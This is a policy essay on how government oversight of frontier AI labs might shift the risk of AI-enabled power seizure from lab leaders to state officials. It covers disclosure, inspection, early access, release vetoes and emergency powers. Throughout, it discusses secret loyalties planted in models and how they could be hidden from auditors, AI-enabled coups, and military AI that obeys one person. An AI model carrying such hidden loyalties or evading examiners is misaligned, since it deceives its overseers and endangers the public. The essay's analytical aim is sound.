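# Government Oversight of Frontier AI Labs and the Risk of Moving Power from Companies to the State

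## The trade-off and the ideas needed to assess it

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Government oversight of these labs ranges from asking them questions to forbidding a release. Governments want it mostly because of cyberattacks and weapons. It could also protect against the labs' leaders, who might one day use their models to take power that nobody gave them. But officials can seize power too, and overseeing a lab may give them some of the means to do so.

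Inspection before release illustrates the trade-off. Suppose officials gain the right to examine a lab's most capable model before the public or the lab's competitors have access to it. A lab leader who plans to use that model to seize power now has to hide the plan from outsiders who have technical staff and a right to inspect. That lowers the plan's chance of success, and probably the chance that anyone tries. But the same right gives officials access to the model before almost anyone else, and some of them may plan to use it to seize power themselves.

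The United States already has a voluntary system close to this. CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (CAISI until autumn 2026), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major US lab was now taking part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that labs frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. There are good reasons for all of these arrangements. For example, a tester can't learn much about how well a model breaks into networks if the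 model refuses to try. But an official with bad intentions would also ask for a model that does not refuse, in a setting that outsiders cannot see.

How much such an official gains depends on what the access permits. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which labs may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, lists the protections that come with this access, including some on use and on insider risk. If these protections hold, officials learn little more than what the model can do, but if they fail, officials can use the model themselves. The benefit of oversight is also smaller than in the imagined case, because CAISI's tests have centred on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A test of what a model knows about pathogens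 would probably not expose a plot by the lab's chief executive.

### The claim and how far it goes

Government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for government officials to do so. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought states this trade-off most plainly in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She gives it as an example of how work against power concentration can backfire. Power concentration here means that a small group gains control over decisions that many people and institutions now share.

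Hadshar went further in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 18 December 2025. She said that some measures against power grabs may only shift the likelihood from one actor to another, and that it is not clear they reduce the risk overall. Besides oversight, she named alignment audits, in which examiners search a model for hidden goals. An audit could uncover a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. This would protect the public from a company planning a coup. But Hadshar also imagines a well-meaning company that hides a loyalty in its systems so that it can deactivate them if a government misuses them to seize power. The audit would remove that safeguard too. Few people would choose to have a private firm hold a secret off switch over an army, but the example shows that the trade-off can arise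 when a company loses a means of resistance, even if no official gains a new power.

In a lab-led seizure, a lab's leaders or staff use AI to capture state power or something equivalent. In a government-led seizure, a head of state, officials or military commanders do the same. If a measure lowers the probability of one kind of seizure but raises the probability of the other, the increase is the measure's countervailing risk.

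Hadshar's argument does not imply that reducing the risk from labs must increase the risk from government by the same amount. A measure might greatly reduce the risk from labs while slightly raising the risk from officials, or it might lower or raise both. Her two statements are one person's reasoning about incentives, and they include no documented case or estimate of the effect's size. They are good reason to check whether a measure would raise the risk from officials, but not yet enough to reject a measure.

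Qureshi also asked whom to trust if the choice became unavoidable. Hadshar thought there was no robust answer. She said that if people were asked whether they would rather have Google or the US government as dictator of the world, some would firmly pick Google and others the government. Those who pick Google are thinking of competence, and those who pick the government are thinking of representation and stronger checks than companies face. These people disagree about how bad each outcome would be, but they can still agree on how much a given measure changes the chance of either one.

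### Why AI changes the problem

Governments have long inspected companies with little concern that the inspectors would take over the state. Seizing power requires the cooperation of many people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will follow him, clerks who will keep the ministries running afterwards, and many others who will at least keep quiet. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Hadshar argues that large projects in general, including launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon, depend on many people's cooperation, which limits how far a project can stray from what those people will accept. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

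Even so, the number of active plotters can be small. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because the plotters persuaded the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. In those cases, others cooperated mostly by standing aside, which they could have refused to do.

AI could weaken this check in two ways. A leader with enough AI labour needs fewer helpers. And as AI systems take over the work of civil servants and soldiers, fewer people remain in posts where a refusal would matter. An AI system in such a post may have no way to report wrongdoing, and whoever trained it may have trained it never to refuse.

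A frontier AI lab also differs from an arms factory because access to its product provides labour, which access to tanks or aircraft never did. An inspector who spends a month in an arms plant gains knowledge but no soldiers. An official who can run a frontier model freely for a month has a staff for that month, and its size depends mainly on how much computing power the official can get.

All this is a contestable forecast. Hadshar said in the interview that she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. Her worry is about systems that can do most or all human work. AI may reach a low limit in the abilities that matter most for seizing power, such as persuasion. Existing institutions may respond in time. Would-be plotters may hold back because they cannot trust their own AI systems, which might turn on them. If the sceptics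 are right, labs are less dangerous, but so is an official with early access to their models, and both sides of the trade-off shrink. The case for oversight would then depend on its ordinary merits.

### Three risk factors

In an April 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the mechanisms behind AI-enabled coups, which are illegitimate seizures of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. They identify three risk factors that either labs or governments could exploit.

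One route is AI that is openly loyal only to the leaders of an institution. A head of state might insist that military and government systems obey him personally, where a human officer would owe allegiance to the constitution, and might later use those systems to cancel an election. Hadshar points out that this route does not require any lab to be far ahead of the others. Several competing labs could supply the systems, because the government had deteriorated and the labs could not agree to refuse. A chief executive could likewise replace employees with AI systems that answer only to him. Inspectors at the lab might notice this, but they do nothing to stop a head of state from doing the same, since he is their superior.

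AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could instruct the lab's current AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, and the lab could eventually sell the resulting systems to ministries and armed forces. The danger grows with the lab's lead, because a lab far ahead is likely to be one of the few suppliers, and outsiders with weaker AI will struggle to detect what it has done. Independent examiners are an obvious remedy, but parts of a government or military could plant a loyalty too, and an overseer with authority over how a lab trains its models would be well placed to try.

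The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If only a handful of people can use the best system for hacking or for strategy, they have an advantage that everyone else cannot match and may not know about. With a large enough lead in hacking, they could disable or take over many military AI systems at once. Inspection ends the lab's exclusivity in the narrow sense that a second group now has the capability too. Whether that helps depends on who is in the second group. A legislature, a court and several agencies with separate chiefs are likely to watch one another. A single office that reports to the president adds one more party that could misuse the model, and it could also make a deal with the lab.

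Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend more government oversight of frontier AI projects, along with rules for how governments themselves may use AI. Hadshar is therefore both the source of the warning and a co-author of the recommendation. The warning and the recommendation are consistent if governments actually adopt and follow those rules. That is a lot to expect, because the officials who gain from oversight would often be the ones who have to write and obey them.

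### Coups, erosion and regulatory misuse

People arguing about power and AI often conflate three things: a coup, a slow erosion of checks on power, and the ordinary misuse of regulatory power. These differ in how often they happen and in what would count as evidence of them.

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power. This includes the self-coup, in which a leader who took office lawfully removes the legal limits on his or her own power. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so the case for worrying about them there depends on the argument that AI removes the need for human helpers. A coup could be a large step toward extreme power concentration, but it would not be enough by itself, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions, even in the most powerful state.

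Erosion has no single decisive day. In the version Hadshar described to Qureshi, elections continue, but biased AI systems from large technology companies help choose the candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. No one has seized power by force, and the law may look much as it did before.

Oversight can also increase the power of the company being overseen, a possibility that the simple trade-off leaves out. 80,000 Hours describes an invented scenario in which the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and lab executives. The leading lab gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to block that lab's merger with a rival, economic models generated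 by the council predict a collapse, and he gives up. By 2035 the executives in effect run the council. The scenario is fiction and only an illustration, but an overseer that depends on the overseen company for its tools could plausibly end up making that company more powerful.

Regulatory misuse, the most familiar of the three, occurs when an official uses a lawful power for something other than its intended purpose, perhaps to punish a critic or favour a competitor. Often the official need not act formally. In jawboning, officials press a company to comply by threatening powers that they have not formally used. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* records that the text of the June 2026 order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. That limits what officials can formally demand, but jawboning is informal, and lawyers at Davis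 Wright Tremaine (2026) still considered it an open question whether the government might use the early-access review to impose "soft mandates" or gain leverage. Anthropic, for example, shared its models with CAISSI under a voluntary agreement in the same spring that the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, after it had refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. This does not show that anyone misused the testing access, but it does suggest that a company in such a position would think hard before declining a voluntary request.

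Evidence of one of these does not by itself establish another. Someone who shows that officials pressured a lab has shown misuse, but not that a coup is close. Repeated pressure could still make a later self-coup easier if it teaches labs to stop refusing, because a refusal might have obstructed the coup. Anyone who relies on that connection has to argue for it.

In all three cases, oversight that restrains a company can also give officials power to abuse. Inspectors may stop a lab from staging a coup, but they may also give a president's allies the model they need to stage their own. Disclosure to a ministry may stop a company from quietly steering public debate, but it may also teach the ministry how to do it. A power to delay a release may keep a lab from hiding a dangerous test result, but an official can also use it to extract a favour.

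An analyst can assess a measure by starting with the risks from labs and from the government without it, then tracing how the measure changes each risk, one specific power at a time. The analyst then weighs the fall in one risk against the rise in the other, giving more weight to either outcome if they consider it worse. The next step is to check whether a different measure would give the same protection with less added risk. Finally, the analyst redesigns the measure to restrain officials as well as the lab, and weighs the two risks again.

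## Estimating the starting risk from labs and from governments

The baseline for judging a measure is the chance that each actor seizes power if nobody adopts the measure. An estimate needs a country and a period, because the risk in the United States over thirty years has little bearing on the risk in Hungary over five. It should also include whatever will probably happen without the measure. If armies will buy autonomous weapons whether or not anyone inspects the labs, the danger from those weapons is part of the baseline and should not count for or against inspection.

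History gives us a rough idea of how often presidents and generals overthrow the legal order, but it tells us almost nothing about labs. The estimates therefore depend mostly on what each actor already has, what it still needs, and who could keep it from getting that.

### What each actor has and still needs

Lab leaders have new models before anyone else. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that labs use new models internally for months before release, that employees can work with versions with few safeguards, and that senior figures influence who gets computing power. When they wrote, no rule required labs to tell the public what their internal models could do. Employees would find it hard to stop a chief executive who demanded unmonitored use of the best model, especially if he said he needed this to work productively.

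Lab leaders have no army and no lawful claim on one. To get one through their models, they would probably have to sell the state AI systems with a secret loyalty and keep anyone from finding it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson explained how hard this might be and said it might turn out to be impossible. Someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the plot. The training data leaves records, and employees may run tests of their own. Specialised systems, perhaps hundreds of different ones, would probably fly the drones instead of a general-purpose model, and the hidden control would have to survive in enough of them while military contractors reviewed the designs. Armed forces already worry about Chinese spies inside the labs, so they have reason to look for this kind of tampering.

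Filan suggested another deterrent. An executive who can train a model to hide its loyalty to him knows that models can hide loyalties, so he should wonder whether this one has goals of its own. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that looks like a bad gamble for someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson was mostly unconvinced. A company willing to sell a model has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and he did not see why adding a loyalty to the chief executive would raise that risk much. But he conceded that a lab that distrusts its own model would hesitate to rush it into the armed forces. A plotter would want to do so before rival companies could supply their own models, because a coup becomes much harder if a competitor's systems control half the army.

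A head of state starts with legal authority, command of the armed forces and a public that is used to obeying. He doesn't have the models, and he would have to intervene heavily in how a lab works to get exclusive access to them. Davidson told Filan that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, which for now makes it very hard for a president to get their active help in seizing power. Judges and legislators can also obstruct him.

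A president can work on these obstacles openly, unlike a chief executive who has to hide an AI's secret loyalty. The president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief because drones have never checked whether their orders were legal. Davidson thinks this goes against the purpose of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that its text rules out a robot army loyal to the president. Elections are a weaker check if events move fast. In another podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), he said that the danger might appear and be settled within a four-year period, with no election in between.

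Military commanders control armed force directly. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) covers coups from 1950 to 2020. Soldiers led most of them, and high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders. A commander's main obstacle to a coup is the other commanders. Davidson relies here on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when every unit comes to expect that it will. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have won, or they call the top generals together, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A minority can win this way even if most soldiers would prefer the old government, because none of them knows what the others think.

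The bluff fails in a mature democracy because each officer expects the others to stay loyal. Even taking the capital may not be enough. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through the rest of society. AI could free a junta from needing the public's cooperation, but commanders don't control the models, and Davidson suspects that the people who buy and set up military software would have more say over its loyalties than officers in the field.

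A lab and a government acting together would have nearly everything needed to seize power. The lab would bring the models and the skill to hide what the models do, and the government would bring soldiers, legal authority and the power to classify the project. Their distrust of each other may be the best remaining check. Forethought illustrates one reason for distrust with a fictional story in which the US government merges frontier AI development into one project in 2030 and gives its director broad authority. He secretly makes everything the project supplies to the military loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with robots. A president who understood this risk would hesitate to enter such a partnership.

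A partnership between labs and the government need not be voluntary. Davidson thinks that several competing companies might be in a weak position if the executive branch demanded models without guardrails. An analyst should estimate the risk of such collusion separately in the baseline, because with only one figure for labs and another for government, it is easy to leave collusion out or count it twice. An oversight scheme might also encourage collusion if it brings officials and lab executives closer together.

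### How often leaders and soldiers have seized power

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 never got beyond a conspiracy, so about 54% of attempts succeeded. Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep another standard list, in which a coup counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. In October 2024 their list had 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful.

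Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt to unseat the sitting executive, so self-coups, in which the executive is the plotter, need a separate count. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who maintain the Colpus dataset, gave one in Asia Times shortly after the South Korean attempt of December 2024. They had recorded 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. Their count excludes power grabs that follow legal procedure. For example, they did not call it a coup when Bolivia's president Evo Morales got his term limits lifted in 2017 with the courts' approval, though this may have damaged democracy.

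The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores the political institutions of almost every country, counted 87 democracies at the end of 2025, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*. About fifteen self-coup attempts in ten years across 87 democracies is roughly 1.7% per democracy per year. If four in five attempts succeed, the average democracy would have about a one-in-three chance of a successful self-coup within thirty years. This estimate is crude because the number of democracies changed over the decade and Chin and Wright may define democracy differently from V-Dem.

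For the United States, one in three is surely too high. Chin and Wright say that self-coups typically don't happen in long-established democracies, which have had time to build habits and institutions that resist them. They do list one American attempt, Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and his vice-president to overturn the 2020 election. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that rich democracies have faced less risk than people often suggest. On this view, even a determined demagogue would find it hard to stop competition between parties.

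Age protects a democracy better against military coups than against takeovers by incumbents. Milan Svolik separated these two kinds of breakdown in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014). He found that the risk of a coup falls sharply and stays low once a new democracy reaches a certain age, but he found no such age for takeovers by incumbents. The United States has had no successful coup in more than two centuries, but this is weaker evidence about the risk of a presidential takeover than about the risk of a military coup.

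The most recent evidence also raises the American figure. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. The country's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell 24% in 2025, taking it from 20th to 51st among 179 countries. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls this the most rapid "executive aggrandizement" in modern history, meaning the executive has gathered power at the expense of other institutions, though it finds elections largely unaffected so far. Democracy is declining in other countries too. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem identifies 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, with 41% of the world's population, and 18 that are becoming more democratic, with 5%. Six of the ten newest cases of decline are in Europe and North America, according to the V-Dem Institute.

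These scores measure erosion and do not translate directly into the probability of a coup. They matter for the baseline because a leader who has already weakened the courts and legislature has fewer people left to stop him.

None of this can be applied to labs, because Powell and Thyne count only plotters from the military or from elites inside the state apparatus. A chief executive could not be listed as the perpetrator. The closest precedent may be the "banana republic" case that Davidson mentions, in which an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country, using someone else's soldiers. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to take over a state, and he gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, who answer to the military, and governments buy from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons built on one company's AI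 could remove both obstacles. The absence of lab-led seizures so far is weak evidence that they are unlikely, because no company has yet had the means.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared emergency martial law at about 10:30 in the evening on 3 December 2024, citing a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". He sent elite military units to occupy key institutions, including the opposition-controlled National Assembly, and crowds gathered to confront the soldiers. According to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, the Assembly voted just after one in the morning to demand an end to martial law, and Yoon said on television at about 4:30 that he would rescind it. All 190 members present, including 18 from his own party, had voted for the demand.

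Accounts differ on why Yoon failed. Chin and Wright attribute most failed self-coups to defections by military and party elites, and they find it very unusual that Yoon seems to have acted without the prior support of his party's leaders. An analysis carried by ArcaMax adds that the military "proved reluctant to attack the protesters". The German research institute GIGA (2025) gives the soldiers less credit. It says that Yoon had politicised the security forces beforehand, that commanders loyal to him went along with the plan, and that opposition parties and civil society were mainly responsible for defeating it.

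Both accounts could be right if senior commanders obeyed and the troops in front of the building held back. Yoon had soldiers at the scene and needed them to stop the Assembly from voting, but for two and a half hours they did not. Their hesitation probably gave the legislators time, though it would have mattered little if the legislators had not been ready to act.

If most of those soldiers had been autonomous systems built to obey the president, they would have attacked a crowd if ordered to. They could also have closed the chamber before enough members arrived, leaving an equally united opposition with nowhere to vote. Yoon would not have needed to automate the whole army. Davidson told Filan that having 10% of military systems loyal to the plotter could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

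Automation could also make refusal more dependable, since a system trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier whose commander is shouting at him. South Korea is only one case, so it supports only a fairly modest conclusion. Human reluctance was probably one of the checks that worked that night, and whoever decides what military AI will refuse to do also decides whether that check remains.

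### What Davidson's numbers can support

Davidson has estimated the risk twice. In his July 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years. Based only on existing political trends, ignoring AI, he would say about 2%. He gave no number for the next five years, but he thought there was some risk in that period, only because AI might soon automate AI research and make very fast progress possible.

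On AXRP he again said 10% for the United States and called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power than they have. He was less sure that a leader would do something as egregious as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would then work. He said two such steps at 40% each would give somewhere around 10%, though the product is 16%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since the risks from the lab route and the executive route might simply add up.

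The uncertain steps in Davidson's explanation mostly concern a coup by a lab. Taken literally, they imply a higher probability of a coup by labs alone than his total for all actors. He was thinking aloud, so his figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement. When Filan asked how likely the different kinds of coup were, Davidson answered by country and never divided the American figure between companies and the executive branch. No later published estimate seems to do so either.

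The numbers are still useful in a limited way. Davidson attributes about four-fifths of the thirty-year risk to AI, so even perfect knowledge of past coups would settle only a small part of his estimate. He also expects the risk to be concentrated in the period when AI takes over work in the economy, the government and the military. He thinks countries will become safer afterwards if those systems preserve the balance of power. A measure that takes fifteen years to build might therefore arrive too late, even if it looks good when the risk is averaged over all thirty years.

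An analyst who accepts Davidson's total but doesn't know how to divide it between government and labs could try seven percentage points for government and three for labs, and then the reverse. If both splits lead to the same conclusion about a measure, nobody has to settle which actor is more dangerous. Often the conclusions will differ, and then whether the measure is worth adopting depends on which split is closer to the truth.

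### Which actor is the greater danger

Those who fear governments more than labs argue that an elected leader who already has an army needs only to make it obey him without question, while a chief executive would have to acquire one in secret. Takeovers by elected leaders also happen through ordinary politics, without any help from AI. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

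Military competition makes this worse. Forethought expects rivalry between states to push armed forces to adopt autonomous systems quickly, and in a crisis a badly vetted system may seem less dangerous than losing a war. Officials who prioritize competition with a foreign power could easily dismiss a warning about coups as speculative. Even if they are right about the foreign threat, they might end up with an army that one person can command alone.

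People who fear labs more than governments point out that labs get the capability first. Filan's first impression was that a coup would be much easier for an AI company, because it has all the AI. A lab has exclusive access by default, while a president would have to take that access from someone. The public can also see and resist much of what a president does, but outsiders have little idea what a chief executive does with an unreleased model, and voters cannot remove him. Davidson sees few effective checks on these executives in practice, and he expects them to use their influence over AI to extend their power at least a little. His example, which falls far short of a coup, is Elon Musk, who by Davidson's account altered the prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk likes.

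Davidson finds considerations on both sides. The disagreement depends largely on whether a lab can hide a loyalty in its AI from capable examiners, and on whether a president can get the courts, the legislature and the armed forces to accept military AI that openly obeys him. Nobody knows the answer to either question yet.

Evidence about both risks will probably appear before the danger does. If researchers deliberately plant secret loyalties in frontier models and independent teams keep failing to find them, someone who fears governments more should raise their estimate of the risk from labs, and raise it further if the armed forces come to depend on one supplier. If the teams find the planted loyalties every time, someone who fears labs more should relax somewhat. That person should also worry more about government if a head of state obtains models without guardrails by demanding them,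 or gets approval for a military system that puts his orders above the law. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson listed other things to watch, including how far the leading labs are ahead of one another and of open models, how much of the government and the military AI already runs, and how much legislators and judges can see of either.

The balance between the two risks varies a great deal by country. Davidson thinks the executive in China and Russia is already at least halfway to absolute power, so the risk from government dominates there. He added that people in China might see a takeover more as entrenching the existing system than as a coup. A country without a frontier lab can still be at risk from a foreign one, because its ministries and army may buy AI that has a secret loyalty. The United States has the leading labs and a powerful executive, so both risks matter.

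A lab's lead affects the risk from labs more than the risk from governments. With two comparable labs, the state can have each company's AI examine the other's for secret loyalties. Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. A lab far ahead of the rest has no comparable rival whose AI could check its own. A long lead also helps a president who wants exclusive access, because he has to take control of only one company. But he can get openly loyal systems without such a lead, so close competition protects the public much less from him than from the labs.

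In the United States, the government probably accounts for more of the starting risk than the labs do, as long as several labs stay close in capability and outside examiners can find what a lab hides. If one lab pulls far ahead and the examiners can no longer keep up, the lab's share of the risk should rise quickly and could exceed the government's.

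## How each oversight power changes the chances of abuse

An oversight power is one specific thing that an overseer is allowed to do, such as demand information or block a release. An official who can take over a lab's computers can do a great deal of harm, while one who can only read its incident reports can do limited harm. The effect of an oversight power on each risk depends on which step of a seizure of power it hinders or makes easier.

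A chief executive who wants to seize power through his lab would need unmonitored use of its best model. He could then make the model's successor secretly loyal to him and hide this until the armed forces have bought it. He could instead use the model to break into military systems or design weapons in secret. An official who wants to seize power needs AI that will not refuse him, enough staff and computing power to use it, and opponents who cannot stop him.

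### Requiring information

A disclosure rule can make a lab report what its models can do, what has gone wrong with them, and who uses them internally. Reports on internal use probably do the most to prevent a lab's leaders from seizing power. If a chief executive's private project uses a tenth of the lab's computing power, that will be hard to explain, and someone who sees the figure can ask about it before the project produces a model loyal to the executive. Forethought wants labs to report who uses their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. The reports would cover unreleased models too, because those models may do the research that produces the next ones.

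The weakness of required risk reports is that the lab writes them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could define a risk report that would be hard for a determined lab to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law, and kept a separate safety policy of its own. A chief executive who is planning a coup will not disclose it, but under a reporting rule he can no longer hide it by saying nothing. He has to falsify the usage records or win over the employees who compile them, and any of those employees could talk.

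The timing of reports also matters. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legal framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. If AI takes over most AI research, a lab might train several generations of models between two risk reports.

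Officials who receive these reports learn which lab has the best hacking model and who controls it, perhaps months before anyone else outside the lab, but they still can't run it. An incident report also gives them some leverage over the lab, because they can leak or investigate the serious failure it describes. If only the president's staff see the reports, his opponents may not know there is anything to ask about. Forethought would therefore share sensitive information with executive officials, legislators from all major parties, expert bodies such as independent auditors, and many of the lab's own employees, and would publish redacted versions. Legislators who know what a model can do are more likely to notice when a president starts demanding it for himself.

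Sharing the material more widely makes it easier for a foreign spy to get hold of it, and legislators without technical staff may not understand what they read. Forethought therefore recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as in the executive.

### Testing and inspecting

Outside testers can find things that a lab leaves out of its reports, but what they find depends on their access. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team that could only query the model failed to find it, while teams that also had the training data succeeded. An inspector who is only allowed to query a finished model would probably miss a loyalty that a capable lab had tried to hide. Inspectors need the training data, the code and the record of who changed what to find one. Forethought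 thinks planting a sophisticated loyalty may take very specific code, which a reviewer could catch.

Inspectors with that access could expose the plot during its longest and most delicate period, when the chief executive has to keep the loyalty hidden. This period lasts from the day he plants the loyalty until the armed forces depend on the system.

Some inspectors may work at the lab permanently. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. thezvi reports that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them all of that access, partly to protect their intellectual property. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists resident government inspectors as an option, on the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

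Government inspectors would learn much of what they would need to misuse a model, including how to get around its safeguards, how the lab trains it, and which changes the lab's reviewers tend to miss. Inspectors who can read the code but not alter it cannot plant a loyalty in the model themselves, though they could tell someone else how. A president who appointed loyalists as resident inspectors would have an informant in every lab who could tell him which executives would resist a demand and which engineers might help.

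### Using a model before others can

Officials who can use a model early for their own work can do more to protect the public, or to harm it, than officials who can only test it on set problems. Defenders can have the model search government and military networks for weaknesses, then repair those weaknesses before a lab leader uses the same model to break in. They can also use it to help examine the lab's next model, which would be difficult with much weaker AI.

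An official planning a coup would value early use of new models more than anything except control of the lab. Forethought expects advanced AI to help with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The official could use it for all of these while his opponents had only older models.

If five labs each released two models a year, and the 30-day early-access periods didn't overlap, he would have early access to some model for 300 days of the year. He would not be ahead for all of that time, because many new models are no better than what a competitor has already released. Still, a short lead that he can renew this often might be nearly as useful as a permanent one. This assumes that he can use the models for his own purposes, which the protections in the American early-access framework are supposed to prevent.

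When the best capabilities are too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing them with several trusted actors, including Congress and auditors. An official could still misuse the model, but he would lose most of his advantage because the people trying to stop him would have it too.

### Blocking training or release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that the US government should be able to block a model's release if outside tests find unacceptable risks. By itself, this power does little to stop a lab-led seizure of power, because a chief executive plotting one would use the model inside the lab and wouldn't need outside customers until he sold a system to the state. A ban on release could even help him, because only his lab would have a model that would otherwise have been available to everyone.

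A power to stop training or internal use affects the plot much earlier. Amodei proposed something similar in a second essay in November. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan, labs would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government could block either step through a defined administrative process. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor. The wait would give inspectors time to look for a disloyal model before it could pass its loyalty to its successor.

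A ban on training is also easier to enforce than a ban on using a finished model. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a lab may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once the model exists, nobody has a reliable way to verify that a lab has deleted every copy. Barnett is worried about catastrophically dangerous AI rather than coups, but his point also applies to a chief executive who claims to have destroyed a banned model.

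The power to block gives officials leverage but no new capability. Frontier labs compete so closely that a month's delay can be very expensive. An official who can delay a lab without giving reasons can ask for a lot in return for not doing it, perhaps a copy of the model without safeguards or a board seat for an ally. The official may never have to use the power formally.

Amodei would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would make the power less useful for extortion, but also less useful against the danger from lab leaders, because a chief executive's plot is not one of the four risks. A test for loss of control might uncover such a plot by chance. A broader power would cover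 plots like this, but would also give a corrupt official more excuses to intervene.

Forethought suggests contracts that let the government and the company each veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. This restrains both sides, because the company can also refuse what government officials want.

### Directing a lab's work

Officials can direct a lab's work through contracts, export controls or emergency law. At a fairly late stage, the state can still prevent a lab from seizing power if it refuses to buy military AI unless inspectors have examined the training data and several companies supply the systems. But officials could instead use contracts to ask for systems that obey the president personally or models that never refuse.

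Export controls restrict where chips and AI technology may go. They would do little against a domestic plot, although officials who track chips closely might discover computing power that a lab had not reported. Barnett proposes that new AI chips contain a mechanism that must confirm their location before they will work, so that states can restrain AI development later if they need to. But whoever decided which locations were acceptable could probably also shut down a lab's computers, giving them leverage over every lab that used the chips.

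Emergency law can go furthest, because it may let officials order a lab to build something or hand something over, while a veto only lets them stop the lab from acting. An official who can give such orders gets the use of the lab's models and engineers, and perhaps secrecy as well. If he takes control of the lab, its leaders can no longer use it to seize power, which reduces the risk from them. But he can now do what they might have done, with the state behind him. He would have the most power if the government merged every lab into a single project.

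### Shared and exclusive powers

Suppose a president's chief of staff is planning a self-coup and learns from a report that a lab has an unusually good hacking model. If both parties in Congress and outside auditors get the same report, they learn as much from it as he does. He can't run the model, and if he asks for it, they will understand why he might want it.

If his office alone has a month of early use, he can do things that nobody else can, and his opponents may not know they are possible. An unreviewed veto gives the lab a strong reason to do what he wants, because only he can lift the ban, even though the veto does not let him run the model. If a court could lift the ban within two weeks, the lab could refuse him and wait for the ruling.

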